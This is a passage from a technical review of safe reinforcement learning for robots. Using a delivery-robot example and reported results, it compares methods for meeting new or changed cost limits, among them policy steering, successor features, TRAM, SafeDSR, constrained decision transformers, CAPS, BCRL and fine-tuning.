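|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no checks | 6% | 16.7 |
| Frozen model, plans checked | 61% | 3.2 |
| Steered, β fixed at 10 | 65% | 2.1 |
| Steered, β adjusted | 83% | 0.7 |
| Projection | 71% | 0.9 |

Most of the improvement came from checking the plans before use. Steering then raised the success rate from 61% to 83%. Projection, which is applied to each plan as the model removes noise, did worse than steering here but better when both methods kept 2.5 centimetres clear of the forbidden regions. With that margin, projection succeeded in every episode in the hardest layout, and steering succeeded in 90%. Checking alone succeeded in 38%, because few of the frozen model's plans left that much room.

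Steering took 1.0 second of computing per control step on data-centre hardware, and projection took about 0.7 seconds, but the delivery robot has only 0.1 seconds per decision. Much of this time is spent running the model repeatedly to find better random inputs. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* that these inputs can have little effect on a confident model. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, the large robot model from the training tests described earlier, changing the input noise by one unit moved the planned actions by only about 0.001 on average.

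Gökmen and colleagues instead add a small push each time the model removes noise. They learn a set of pushes in advance from existing demonstrations, measure how each one moves the gripper, and combine them to steer the gripper to a target. On hard simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of π<sub>0.5</sub> from 5.3% to 20.6%. On a real robot arm, the average score rose from 32% to 79%. The method steers toward targets but doesn't enforce limits, and it too can only make existing motions more likely.

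A second diffusion model can also learn to steer the frozen one, as in *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Ding and colleagues show that combining the two models at every step only approximates the product of their final action probabilities. So an operator can't rely on the exact formula for a product of experts, and has to measure how often the combined controller breaks the limit.

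## Choosing among several frozen policies, compared with retraining

Steering can't make a frozen policy take a route it never takes. An operator with several frozen policies may have more routes available, since one policy may have learned to take route A, another route B and a third route C. The operator then needs a way to predict how each policy would do under the new constraint, and a rule for choosing among them while the system runs.

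Separate policies are also useful when objectives conflict. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that performs acrobatics with three policies: one carries out the manoeuvre, one aborts it, and one controls the fall to limit damage. A single network would have to balance the task against damage in one set of weights, and it couldn't combine aborting and falling because their objectives conflict.

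### Predicting how a stored policy will do

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of each step, such as distance covered or people passed. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the list of features and *w* the list of weights, the reward is their dot product, *f* · *w*: each feature times its weight, added up. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy π. They call these totals successor features:

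$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w .$$

The equation on the right holds because the weights are constant throughout an episode, so they can come outside the sum. If the operator changes the weights, computing the policy's new value takes one dot product and no training.

For the delivery robot, the two features could be the reward for speed and the number of close passes. The stored totals are then (10, 4) for the policy that takes A, (7, 1) for B and (4, 0) for C. If the operator subtracts 2 for each close pass, the weights are (1, −2) and the policies score 2, 5 and 4. The robot should take B, which the operator can work out from the stored totals without any new runs.

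The method works only for features that engineers chose to record in advance. If the city introduced a rule about blocking wheelchair ramps, the robot would have no stored total for that feature. Newer systems called behavioural foundation models, described in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), are meant to avoid this limit. They train on data without any rewards and can then produce a policy for a new reward immediately. One kind, the forward-backward representation, learns its own features and can in theory represent any reward function, according to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The operator still has to express the constraint as a reward and choose its weight.

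### Switching along the way

A controller doesn't have to stay with one stored policy for a whole trip. Under generalised policy improvement, the rule that Barreto and colleagues introduced with successor features, it takes the action

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

At each state, the controller finds the action that would yield the most reward if one of the stored policies took over afterwards. It takes that action and repeats the calculation in the next state.

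*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commuter who wants to stop at café A and then café B. One known route passes A, another passes B, and a third goes through a park before reaching A and then B. The best trip goes straight to A and continues to B, which none of the three routes does. The rule produces this trip by following the first route to A and then switching to the third.

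If the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If they are off by up to ε, it may fall short of the best stored policy by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε when γ = 0.99. The guarantee is only relative to the stored policies, not the best possible policy. In the 2020 tests, a simulated robot that had learned to seek coffee and to seek food could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food. An agent that learned this task from scratch did much worse at first but eventually overtook the robot.

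With a constraint, the guarantee is weaker. An engineer can treat *r* − λ*c* as the reward, and the combined policy will then be at least as good on that total, but it may get there by earning more reward and violating the constraint more. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore stores successor features for cost as well as reward, and chooses λ by running the usual multiplier update on the stored totals instead of on new episodes. For the delivery robot with a limit of 2, this gives λ = 1, the same value as in Lagrangian training, without the close passes that training caused.

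At that value of λ, the robot still has to randomise between A and B, and Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how to find randomised policies with a similar guarantee. In their simulated tests, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and updating the estimate less often led to more failures. Two constrained methods that learned each task without transfer did not converge in the amount of training they were given.

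### TRAM's risk penalty

Chehade and colleagues use a simpler penalty in their method, TRAM. It scores each stored policy π<sub>j</sub> by

$$S_j(s,a)=Q^{\pi_j}(s,a)-\lambda\,\rho_j$$

and takes the action with the highest score over all the policies. *Q* is the policy's value for the new task, and ρ<sub>j</sub> is its risk, which the operator can define after training. It could be the time the policy spends near a hazard, how far its behaviour departs from that of a trusted policy, or how much its reward varies from step to step.

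Each policy has a single ρ<sub>j</sub>, measured from the start of the episode, which TRAM uses in every state. This makes the calculation fast, but the penalty remains after the robot has passed the hazard. This value also doesn't account for what happens when the robot switches policies partway through the episode.

Suppose the delivery robot has two stored policies for a wide road, one for each pavement.

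| Policy | Reward, first half | Reward, second half | Road crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| North pavement | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| South pavement | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Switching halfway | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The north policy is worth 8 at the start and the south policy 7, so the robot sets off on the north pavement. Halfway along, the north policy would earn 3 more, while the south policy would cross the road and earn 5, so TRAM switches to the south policy. Neither stored policy crosses traffic when run from the start, so both have a risk of zero, and no value of λ would prevent the crossing. Feng and colleagues' rule could prevent it because its cost estimate depends on the current state, so the south policy's predicted cost from the north pavement includes the crossing.

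Chehade and colleagues prove that, with exact values, TRAM earns at least as much as the least risky stored policy, but they don't prove that it meets a risk limit. For some kinds of risk, they show that TRAM's risk is at most a weighted average of the stored policies' risks plus a second term. That term depends on how much the combined policy's movements differ from the stored policies' movements, mixed with the same weights. In the pavement example the average is zero, so the bound is just the second term. To measure that term, the operator has to run the combined policy, preferably in a simulator.

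The choice is even harder for teams of robots. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) reports that when each agent chooses separately, the team can do worse than it would with its best stored joint policy. Synchronising the agents' choices avoids this, but the team then can't meet objectives that need a combination no stored joint policy contains.

### Tests with new hazards

Chehade and colleagues tested TRAM on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They started with four stored policies trained to reach different goals without regard for risk, then added a new goal and a forbidden region. When the arm switched among the policies without a risk penalty, its tip entered the region in 85 of 100 trials. With TRAM, it did so in 26, but it finished slightly further from the goal.

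In a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task with a circular forbidden region, the share of episodes in which the robot entered the region fell from 50.2% to 20.9% over 1,000 episodes. An older method that penalises variation in the return improved only modestly on the unpenalised rule. Variation is a poor measure of this risk because a robot that drives through the same hazard every time may have a steady return.

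These reductions are large, but a controller that enters a forbidden region in a fifth or a quarter of its runs cannot replace a safety filter.

### Against a retrained policy

Chehade and colleagues also compared TRAM with retraining, using a different goal in the same navigation task. They gave TRAM 39 stored policies, none trained on that goal. For comparison, they trained one policy from scratch with constrained PPO, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. The target limit on episodes entering the forbidden region tightened from 30% to 10% over the first 400,000 of 750,000 training steps. The full training run took about 40 minutes.

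The last column below divides the second by the first, to show how many episodes with a violation the operator gets for each success.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Entered the region | Violations per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% | 0.24 |
| TRAM, λ = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% | 0.57 |
| TRAM, λ = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% | 0.79 |
| TRAM, λ = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |

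The weights were so large because the stored policies' values ranged from about 100 to 100,000, while the risk was a probability. In Reacher, the weight was 5.

Constrained PPO learned the task but missed its safety target by a wide margin. TRAM got below 10% without any training on the new task, but only by failing to reach the goal nine times out of ten. At the two lower weights, the retrained policy was better on both measures, so Chehade and colleagues' conclusion that neither method dominates holds only at the highest weight.

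Even at the highest weight, λ = 1,000,000, TRAM seems to do worse than running the retrained policy on a random 36% of occasions and leaving the robot parked otherwise. If a parked robot never enters the region, this strategy would lead to violations in 8.6% of episodes, the same as TRAM, but the robot would reach the goal in 36% instead of 10%. Running TRAM at λ = 64,000 on 24% of occasions and parking the robot otherwise would give the same violation rate and about 15% success. So most of the safety at λ = 1,000,000 seems to come from the robot not getting anywhere, rather than from finding a way around the hazard.

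TRAM did better when the new constraint was milder. Chehade and colleagues varied the radius of the forbidden region, which was 0.18 in the comparison above, and ran 300 episodes for each radius.

| Radius | Reached goal, λ = 64,000 | Entered region | Reached goal, λ = 1,000,000 | Entered region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 78% | 12% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.09 | 61% | 17% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.18 | 62% | 34% | 12% | 12% |
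| 0.30 | 65% | 56% | 9% | 19% |

With the smallest region and λ = 128,000, the robot reached the goal in 60% of episodes and entered the region in 7%, which would meet a 10% limit with a more tolerable loss of success. Tuning λ is not straightforward, though. At a radius of 0.18, raising it from 128,000 to 256,000 increased violations from 27% to 33% and lowered success from 33% to 27%. Some of this may be due to chance, and some to switching among policies with similar risks.

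Switching did help in one test, which used a radius of 0.09 and a slightly different risk formula. Picking one stored policy for the whole episode gave 46% success, with violations in 29% of episodes. Switching at every step raised success to 72% and lowered violations to 22%.

The comparison with retraining covers one task and one training run of one algorithm. It doesn't show that retraining can't meet a 10% target, since an engineer whose first policy came out at 24% would normally train again with a lower target or for longer. It also doesn't show how TRAM would do with a library that included more suitable policies. All 39 policies were trained without regard to risk, and if none of them provides a good way around the region, a penalty can only change which bad option is selected.

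### When retraining becomes cheaper

Chehade and colleagues also report computing times, which allow a rough estimate of when each approach takes less time overall. Training the constrained policy took about 2,420 seconds. TRAM took 2.65 seconds to choose the actions for a 1,000-step episode with 20 stored policies. If running the retrained network takes almost no time, retraining takes less total time after about 910 episodes (2,420 / 2.65) under the same constraint.

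That figure leaves out the time needed to measure the risks. In these tests, the risk was the probability of entering the region, so each new region required running every stored policy again in simulation, at 0.94 seconds per run. The table assumes that the simulations run one after another and that the time to choose actions grows in proportion to the number of policies.

| Runs per stored policy | Preparation, 20 policies | Break-even | Preparation, 39 policies | Break-even |
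|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 910 episodes | None | 470 episodes |
| 50 | 16 minutes | 560 episodes | 31 minutes | 110 episodes |
| 100 | 31 minutes | 200 episodes | 61 minutes | Retraining is cheaper from the start |

With 39 processors, the 61 minutes would shrink to about a minute and a half, although the total computation would be the same. The first row applies if the operator defines risk as time spent in the region and has recorded where each policy goes. The operator can then calculate the new risk quickly from the stored data.

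An operator who doesn't already have the stored policies also has to train them. If each takes as long to train as the constrained policy did, a library of 20 takes more than 13 hours. With 100 episodes per constraint and no new simulation runs, TRAM saves about 36 minutes per change, so the total time saved exceeds the library's training time at the 23rd change. With 50 runs per policy at each change, reaching that point takes 40 changes.

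These numbers come from small networks and a task that needed few training steps. At the same speed, the 35 million steps that Spoor and colleagues used per policy would take 31 hours, and the first break-even figure would rise from 910 episodes to about 43,000. Reuse therefore saves far more computation on harder tasks, if the stored policies are good enough.

But computation is rarely the main consideration. Suppose the delivery robot had the success rates from the comparison and made 20-minute trips. With TRAM at the highest weight, it could start at once, and in the first hour it would make three trips and complete 0.3 deliveries on average. A robot that waited 40 minutes for retraining would make one trip in that hour and almost certainly complete the delivery. At λ = 64,000, TRAM would average 3.8 deliveries in the first two hours, but by then the retrained robot would have caught up,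 with 4 deliveries.

Failed trips also affect safety if the operator has to repeat them until the parcel arrives. At the highest weight, TRAM would enter the forbidden region on 0.84 trips per completed delivery, three and a half times as often as the retrained policy. The case for TRAM is therefore strongest when the constraint is mild or short-lived, or when the operator can't retrain at all, for example because rules forbid changes to a deployed model.

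### Relearning only the cost

The idea of Girstl and colleagues, to learn costs separately from movements, is a compromise between reuse and retraining. Their method, SafeDSR, keeps one policy rather than a library and has four parts:

1. A network turns each state and action into 128 features.
2. One list of 128 weights predicts the immediate reward from these features, and another predicts the immediate cost.
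3. A second network, with about 50,000 weights, learns the successor features.
4. The controller multiplies the successor features by each list to get the expected return and total cost, and takes the action with the highest return minus λ times the cost.

If the hazards move, engineers collect examples of the new cost and refit the 128 cost weights, which is ordinary curve fitting. They may also need to adjust the penalty λ.

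Girstl and colleagues first tested whether SafeDSR could learn a constrained task at all. A simulated agent had to cross one, two or three rooms to reach a goal while spending at most 5 steps in forbidden cells. The table gives the number of times it reached the goal within this limit during 500,000 training steps, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. In SafeDQN, their comparison method, a single network learns the value of *r* − λ*c* directly.

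| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 |
| Best of 11 standard methods | 6,899 | 9 | 0 |

SafeDSR was well behind in one room and far ahead in the others. Girstl and colleagues suspect that many of the standard methods failed because they explored too little. SafeDSR and SafeDQN took a random action a quarter of the time. Girstl and colleagues also tuned SafeDSR but left the standard methods at their default settings. SafeDQN is a better comparison because it explored the same way, but SafeDSR made ten updates at each training step and used batches twice as large. Separating cost from movement is therefore probably not the only reason for SafeDSR's lead. In three rooms, its average cost at the end of training was 5.8, slightly over the limit.

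They then changed the forbidden area after training. It began as a diamond that the agent had to walk around. In one test it became a large square that left only narrow safe strips. In another, the safe and forbidden areas swapped places, so the agent had to walk where it had learned not to go. Refitting only the reward and cost weights moved the agent's paths towards the new safe area in the square test, and the agent also found an acceptable path in the reversed one. Girstl and colleagues show these results mainly as maps of the paths. They caution against comparing success rates before and after the change, because the new layouts differ in difficulty, and they don't report how long training a policy from scratch would have taken.

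In Chehade and colleagues' navigation tests, a version of SafeDSR entered the forbidden region more often than TRAM did. However, they froze this version completely, so it couldn't relearn the cost, which is the main thing SafeDSR was designed to do.

SafeDSR needs a small set of discrete actions, since it compares them one by one, and good features are hard to learn for complicated systems. The features are also likely to be worst in areas the old constraint kept the agent out of. Girstl and colleagues therefore pretrained the feature network on observations from random positions, including the forbidden areas. Further training of the whole system then generally improved the agent's paths after a constraint change, whereas without pretraining it sometimes made them worse. They suggest that a warehouse operator could get the same benefit by adding random images of the empty warehouse to the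 training data, to cover places the robot isn't yet allowed to go.

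## Training in advance for a range of limits

Engineers can also prepare a controller for cost limits that are not yet known. They can train one conditioned policy, which takes the limit as an input, or train several policies for different trade-offs and switch between them at run time.

### A policy with the limit as an input

For the delivery robot, the ideal conditioned policy takes C when the cost limit *d* is 0, B when it is 1, and A when it is 4. At a limit of 2, it uses the mix of A and B described earlier.

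An operator with separate policies for limits of 1 and 4 could get the same mix by choosing between them at random before each trip. Blending the two policies' actions is riskier. If one policy passes a building on the left and the other passes it on the right, the average of their actions steers into the building.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early online method, CCPO, that trains a single policy for a whole range:

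1. A few policies, each with its own limit, collect experience. In the main tests the limits were 20, 40 and 60.
2. Neural networks learn to estimate the return and total cost of each action at any limit.
3. For many limits, including ones that no policy used, the algorithm calculates the best action probabilities.
4. One network learns to reproduce those probabilities, with the limit as an input.

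The second step depends on splitting each value into two lists of numbers:

$$Q(s,a,d)=\psi(s,a)\cdot z(d).$$

The list ψ describes the state and action, and *z* describes the limit. To estimate values at a limit of 30, the algorithm computes *z*(30) and takes its dot product with ψ, without collecting any data at that limit. It learns one pair of lists for reward and another for cost. Successor features use a similar product, but their second list holds the weights of the reward.

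The third step reweights the current policy, much as in steering:

$$q(a\mid s,d)\propto\pi(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a,d)-\lambda Q_c(s,a,d)}{\eta}\Big).$$

CCPO solves a small optimisation problem for each limit to find λ, the weight given to cost, and η, which keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. Solving these problems makes CCPO slower than ordinary Lagrangian training.

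Yao and colleagues tested it at 13 limits from 10 to 70, with simulated robots that had to run down a corridor or around a circle. They also tried giving the limit as an input to a standard Lagrangian algorithm, and blending the actions of the two policies with the nearest limits. The table gives the average excess over the limit.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as an extra input | Blended actions (PPO) | Blended actions (TRPO) |
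|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Drone, corridor | 0.2 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 48.0 |
| Four-legged robot, corridor | 3.1 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on every task but the last, where blending the TRPO policies was safer and earned about 5% less reward. Even with policies trained for six limits instead of three, blending exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5 on the first four tasks, compared with 0.7 for CCPO with three. Without the split into ψ and *z*, CCPO's excess on the drone's circle task rose from 0.3 to 8.7.

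Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess at limits not used in training, and this bound shrinks as more policies collect data. The proof assumes that each number in *z* is roughly a polynomial in the limit. The bound applies only within the interval that the training limits divide evenly, not to stricter or looser limits.

### Asking for a total cost

In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) make the limit an input to a policy that learns only from logs. The policy is a transformer, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. Here the sequence is a logged episode, and the next item is an action.

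Engineers label every step with the reward and the cost still to come in its episode. The network learns to predict the logged action from these two totals and the recent states and actions. At run time, the operator sets a target for each total, and the controller subtracts each step's reward and cost from the targets. If the cost target is 10 and the robot has made three close passes, for a total cost of 3, the network chooses its next action using a cost target of 7.

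The operator can ask for an impossible combination, such as a reward of 10 at a cost of 1 in the three-route example. The network might then meet the reward target but exceed the cost target. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues generate impossible requests during training and pair each one with the best logged episode that respects its cost target, which is route B in this example. The network learns from these pairs to fall short on reward rather than exceed the cost target.

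With relabelling, the policy stayed within the cost limit of 10 on all five tasks, and its cost averaged 72% of the limit. Without relabelling, the average was 154%.

When Liu and colleagues raised the cost target above the highest total cost in the logs, the actual cost levelled off. A simpler imitation policy that also took the limit as an input either incurred far more cost or lost reward. So with this method, loosening the limit beyond the range of the logs seems harmless, but the operator gains nothing.

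Tightening the limit below that range is harder. In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a similar transformer and add a second network, which predicts the future cost of several candidate actions and rejects any that would exceed the limit. The actual cost kept falling as they tightened the limit, but they warn that logs alone may not be enough for limits outside the range the logs cover. Their remedy is to run the policy with a target somewhat below the new limit, add the resulting episodes to the data and train further. The robot may exceed the limit during those runs.

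### Why the cost misses its target

The total that the robot incurs can differ from the total that the operator asks for, even within the range of the logs. Wachi and colleagues plotted the actual total against the target for trained constrained decision transformers. Depending on the task, the actual total was above the target, far below it, or above some targets and far below others.

Scarce data is one reason. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on the gap between target and result that is proportional to

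$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2 ,$$

where α is the smallest probability that a logged episode has exactly the requested return and cost, ε is the chance that a step has an unexpected outcome, and *H* is the number of steps. If one episode in 100 matches the request, the bracket is 102. If one in 10,000 does, it is 10,002. The most attractive requests, for high reward at low cost, are often the rarest in the logs. As stated, the cost inequality restricts only how far the actual cost can fall below its target, so it isn't a safety guarantee.

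*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by realigning the cost labels before training. It proves that the average cost then stays within the limit if the safety margin is larger than the error in predicted cost per step multiplied by the number of steps. With an error of 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the margin would have to exceed 20, which is as large as many of the limits in these tests.

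Wachi and colleagues accept that the targets will be inaccurate and tune them on the real system. Their method, PLS, first trains a constrained decision transformer on logs. It then starts from a pair of reward and cost targets that the operator knows to be safe, usually low ones. After each batch of episodes, it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the cost of untried pairs and the uncertainty of each prediction. It tries a new pair only if a cautious upper estimate of the cost is within the limit. After identifying the safe pairs, it looks for the one with the highest reward.

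PLS leaves a wide safety margin. With 400 possible settings and a 5% allowed chance of failure, its upper estimate starts about 4.4 standard deviations above the predicted cost. In return, the guarantee covers the tuning period as well as the final policy. With at least 95% probability, every setting that PLS tries has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee depends on the safe starting point, knowledge of how sharply cost can change between nearby settings, and an accurate statistical model. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice. They also prove that PLS finds nearly the best targets, but the underlying policy may still be far from the best possible.

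With a limit of 20, PLS stayed within the limit on all nine simulated tasks, while the untuned transformer exceeded it on two. Tuning corrected both excessive cost and excessive caution. On one circle task, it reduced the cost from 2.23 times the limit to 0.77, with a small loss of reward. On a hopping robot that had been needlessly cautious, it raised the normalised reward from 0.68 to 0.83, and the cost was still less than half the limit.

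### Switching between bold and cautious policies

The second design keeps several policies, as TRAM does, but includes at least one trained to avoid cost. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) call their version CAPS in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Training uses logged data and an ordinary offline learning algorithm. One run learns *Q*<sub>r</sub>, the highest future reward after each action, and another learns *Q*<sub>c</sub>, the lowest future cost. Engineers extract a reward-maximizing policy from *Q*<sub>r</sub> and a cost-minimizing policy from *Q*<sub>c</sub>. With little extra computation, they can add intermediate policies that favour actions with a high *Q*<sub>r</sub> − λ*Q*<sub>c</sub>, for different values of λ.

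At each step, CAPS does the following:

1. Every policy proposes an action.
2. CAPS keeps the actions for which the cost so far plus *Q*<sub>c</sub> is at most the limit.
3. Among these, it takes the one with the highest *Q*<sub>r</sub>.
4. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest *Q*<sub>c</sub>.

An action passes if the robot could still finish within the limit by behaving as cautiously as possible from then on. The limit appears only in the second step, so the operator can change it even halfway through an episode.

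Suppose the delivery robot has only a bold policy, which proposes A, and a cautious one, which proposes C. With a limit of 2, CAPS rejects A because its cost would be 4, so it takes C and earns 4. An intermediate policy with λ = 2 would propose B, which meets the limit and earns 7. CAPS still could not reach the 8 that a random mix earns, because it applies the limit to each trip.

Most controllers can switch between policies thousands of times in an episode, so intermediate policies are less important for them. Chemingui and colleagues found in tests that four policies did somewhat better than two, and eight did little better than four. They used two policies in their main comparison.

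If the estimates of *Q*<sub>c</sub> are exact and the limit is achievable, the expected cost is at most

$$d+T\epsilon ,$$

where *T* is the number of steps and ϵ measures luck: how much the lowest future cost can differ between the possible outcomes of one action. Without randomness, ϵ is 0 and the limit holds exactly. But if ϵ is 0.05 in an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound allows an excess of 50.

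The tests used DSRL, a benchmark of logs from 38 simulated tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight with other robots and nine with cars in traffic. They ran each method with three different limits per task. CAPS stayed within the limit on 34 tasks with one learning algorithm (IQL) and on 30 with another (SAC+BC), while the constrained decision transformer did so on 19. CPQ, which trains a separate policy for each limit, stayed within the limit on about 20 tasks, but nine of those were the driving tasks, where it earned less reward than the worst logged episode.

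These counts are based on a lenient test. A task passes if the cost divided by the limit averages at most 1 over the three limits, so a policy can exceed the strictest limit by half and still pass if it stays well within the other two. Chemingui and colleagues also tested stricter and looser pairs of limits, using the higher limit in each pair for Safety-Gymnasium.

| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | Constrained decision transformer |
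|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

At the strictest limits, CAPS failed on more than half the tasks, perhaps partly because of its cautious policy. Chemingui and colleagues have both policies share most of one network, which improved results overall but made the cautious policy less cautious. In one navigation task with SAC+BC, that policy's cost rose from nearly 0 to about 20. CAPS can't reliably meet a limit of 10 if its most cautious policy incurs a cost of 20.

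### Budgets that allow for luck

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) combines the two designs in a method called BCRL. Like CAPS, BCRL first learns the lowest future cost of each action. It then trains one policy that takes the remaining budget as an input. For each logged step, the algorithm draws a random budget large enough to cover the logged action, calculates the budget that would be left, and uses the result as a training example. A single step can therefore train the policy for many different limits.

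Counting down the budget causes problems when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot has 5 units left and takes an action that uses none immediately. Half the time it ends up in a state where it needs at least 1 more unit, and half the time in one where it needs at least 7. The average is 4, so the action appears to fit the budget, but from the second state the robot can't stay within 5 units.

Brahmanage and Kumar's rule gives each new state its own minimum plus whatever was spare before the move:

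$$\delta'=V_c(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_c(s,a)}{\gamma} .$$

Here δ is the old budget, δ′ is the new one, and *V*<sub>c</sub> is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. The robot had 1 unit to spare, so ignoring discounting, its new budget is 2 in the lucky state and 8 in the unlucky one, and the average is still 5. If the estimates are exact and the limit is achievable, this keeps the expected cost within the limit without the extra *T*ϵ, although the cost of an unlucky episode can exceed the limit.

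The rule may also exclude some policies that would have met the limit. In a small grid world where the best possible policy could be calculated, BCRL earned slightly less reward than that policy when moves were unreliable and the same reward when moves were reliable.

On DSRL, BCRL passed all 38 tasks by the same averaged measure. Its average reward was close to that of CAPS on the robot tasks and much higher on the driving tasks (0.69 compared with 0.38). It sometimes passed only narrowly. On a swimming robot, for example, its cost averaged 99% of the limit and varied widely between runs.

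Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait and tested them in a simulator that replayed the other ships' recorded paths. The human captains came within 555 metres of another vessel in 30% of the test episodes. BCRL did so in 26% and reached its destination in 88%. CAPS came that close in 23% but reached its destination in only 73%. The replayed ships couldn't react to the controlled one, so these rates may differ in real traffic.

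### A new number or a new cost

All of these methods let the operator set a new limit on a cost the controller was already trained on. A city that lowers the permitted number of close passes from 2 to 1 per trip changes only that limit. If the logs include enough trips with at most one close pass, the robot needs no further training.

A controller trained for a range of close-pass limits has no cost estimates for a rule against blocking wheelchair ramps. Even a close-pass limit of zero would let the robot stand on an empty ramp. The same problem arises with a newly closed street, unless closures were part of the cost during training and the robot can see where they are.

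Old logs can be useful for a new cost if they contain the right measurements. Zhang and colleagues took logs with no recorded cost, calculated the total torque of the robot's joints afterwards and used it as the cost. The delivery robot's operator could do the same for ramps if the logs include positions and a map shows the ramps. The operator would not need new driving data but would have to retrain the policy.

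An operator can also prepare for several costs at once. Brahmanage and Kumar describe a version of their method with a separate budget for each cost. Engineers could include a cost for ramps from the start and set a very generous limit on it until the city introduces a rule.

The method in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to handling an unfamiliar cost. Its agent can adapt to constrained problems it didn't see in training, but it does this by learning from its own recent episodes, so someone still has to measure the new cost while the agent runs.

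### The price of preparing

Training for many limits can take little more work than training for one. CAPS needs two full offline runs and an extraction step that takes little computation, however many limits the operator later uses. Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL trained in a few minutes on a single graphics card, while the methods they compared it with took two to three hours. CCPO takes more work because it has to run several policies online to collect experience. PLS needs trial runs on the real system, but its measurements of how targets affect cost remain useful when the limit changes.

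A policy that covers many limits might do worse at each one than a policy trained for that limit alone. Bai and colleagues provide some evidence on this with RCDT, which adds a cost penalty to the constrained decision transformer and gives more weight to logged episodes with high reward and low cost. They compared RCDT with TraC, which trains a new policy for every limit, on 34 of the DSRL tasks.

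| Method | Policies per task | Tasks over the limit | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, other robots | Reward, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision transformer | One | 11 of 34 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| RCDT | One | 5 of 34 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TraC | One per limit | 4 of 34 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

RCDT earned more reward than TraC and exceeded the limit on one more task, so a single policy trained for many limits doesn't have to be much worse than one trained for a single limit. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would train the same algorithm both ways. The 34 tasks also leave out four button-pressing tasks, where the constrained decision transformer's cost was about three times the limit in Chemingui and colleagues' tests.

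Preparing in advance looks cheaper than retraining each time for an operator who expects the same limit to change several times, or who supplies robots to cities with different limits. The case is weaker for a strict limit near the lowest cost in the logs, where examples are scarce. Retraining on the same logs would face the same shortage, so the operator would need new data from a simulator or careful trials.

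## Fine-tuning an existing policy and keeping its old safety

An operator whose controller wasn't prepared for a new constraint can continue training the old policy instead of starting again. A trained policy can be a worse starting point than random weights, even though it already does most of the job and so should save time. Training it for a new task can also make it unsafe on the old one.

### When a warm start is worse than none

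Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, show this on BallCircle, a task in which a simulated ball has to circle quickly without leaving a permitted zone. They trained a policy from logs, then continued training it online with a Lagrangian algorithm, an approach they call a warm start. They kept the cost limit at 20 throughout and ran three episodes for each update.

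| BallCircle | Reward after 100 updates | Cost | Reward after 500 updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 171 | 88.9 | 242 | 10.9 |
| Plain warm start | 55 | 0.0 | 177 | 18.5 |
| Marvel (their method) | 580 | 19.2 | 604 | 19.8 |

The policy from the logs had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. In its first 100 updates, the warm start lost two-thirds of that reward and incurred no cost, although the limit was 20. After 1,500 episodes, it had barely improved on its starting point. Training from scratch far exceeded the cost limit at first but ended with 37% more reward than the warm start.

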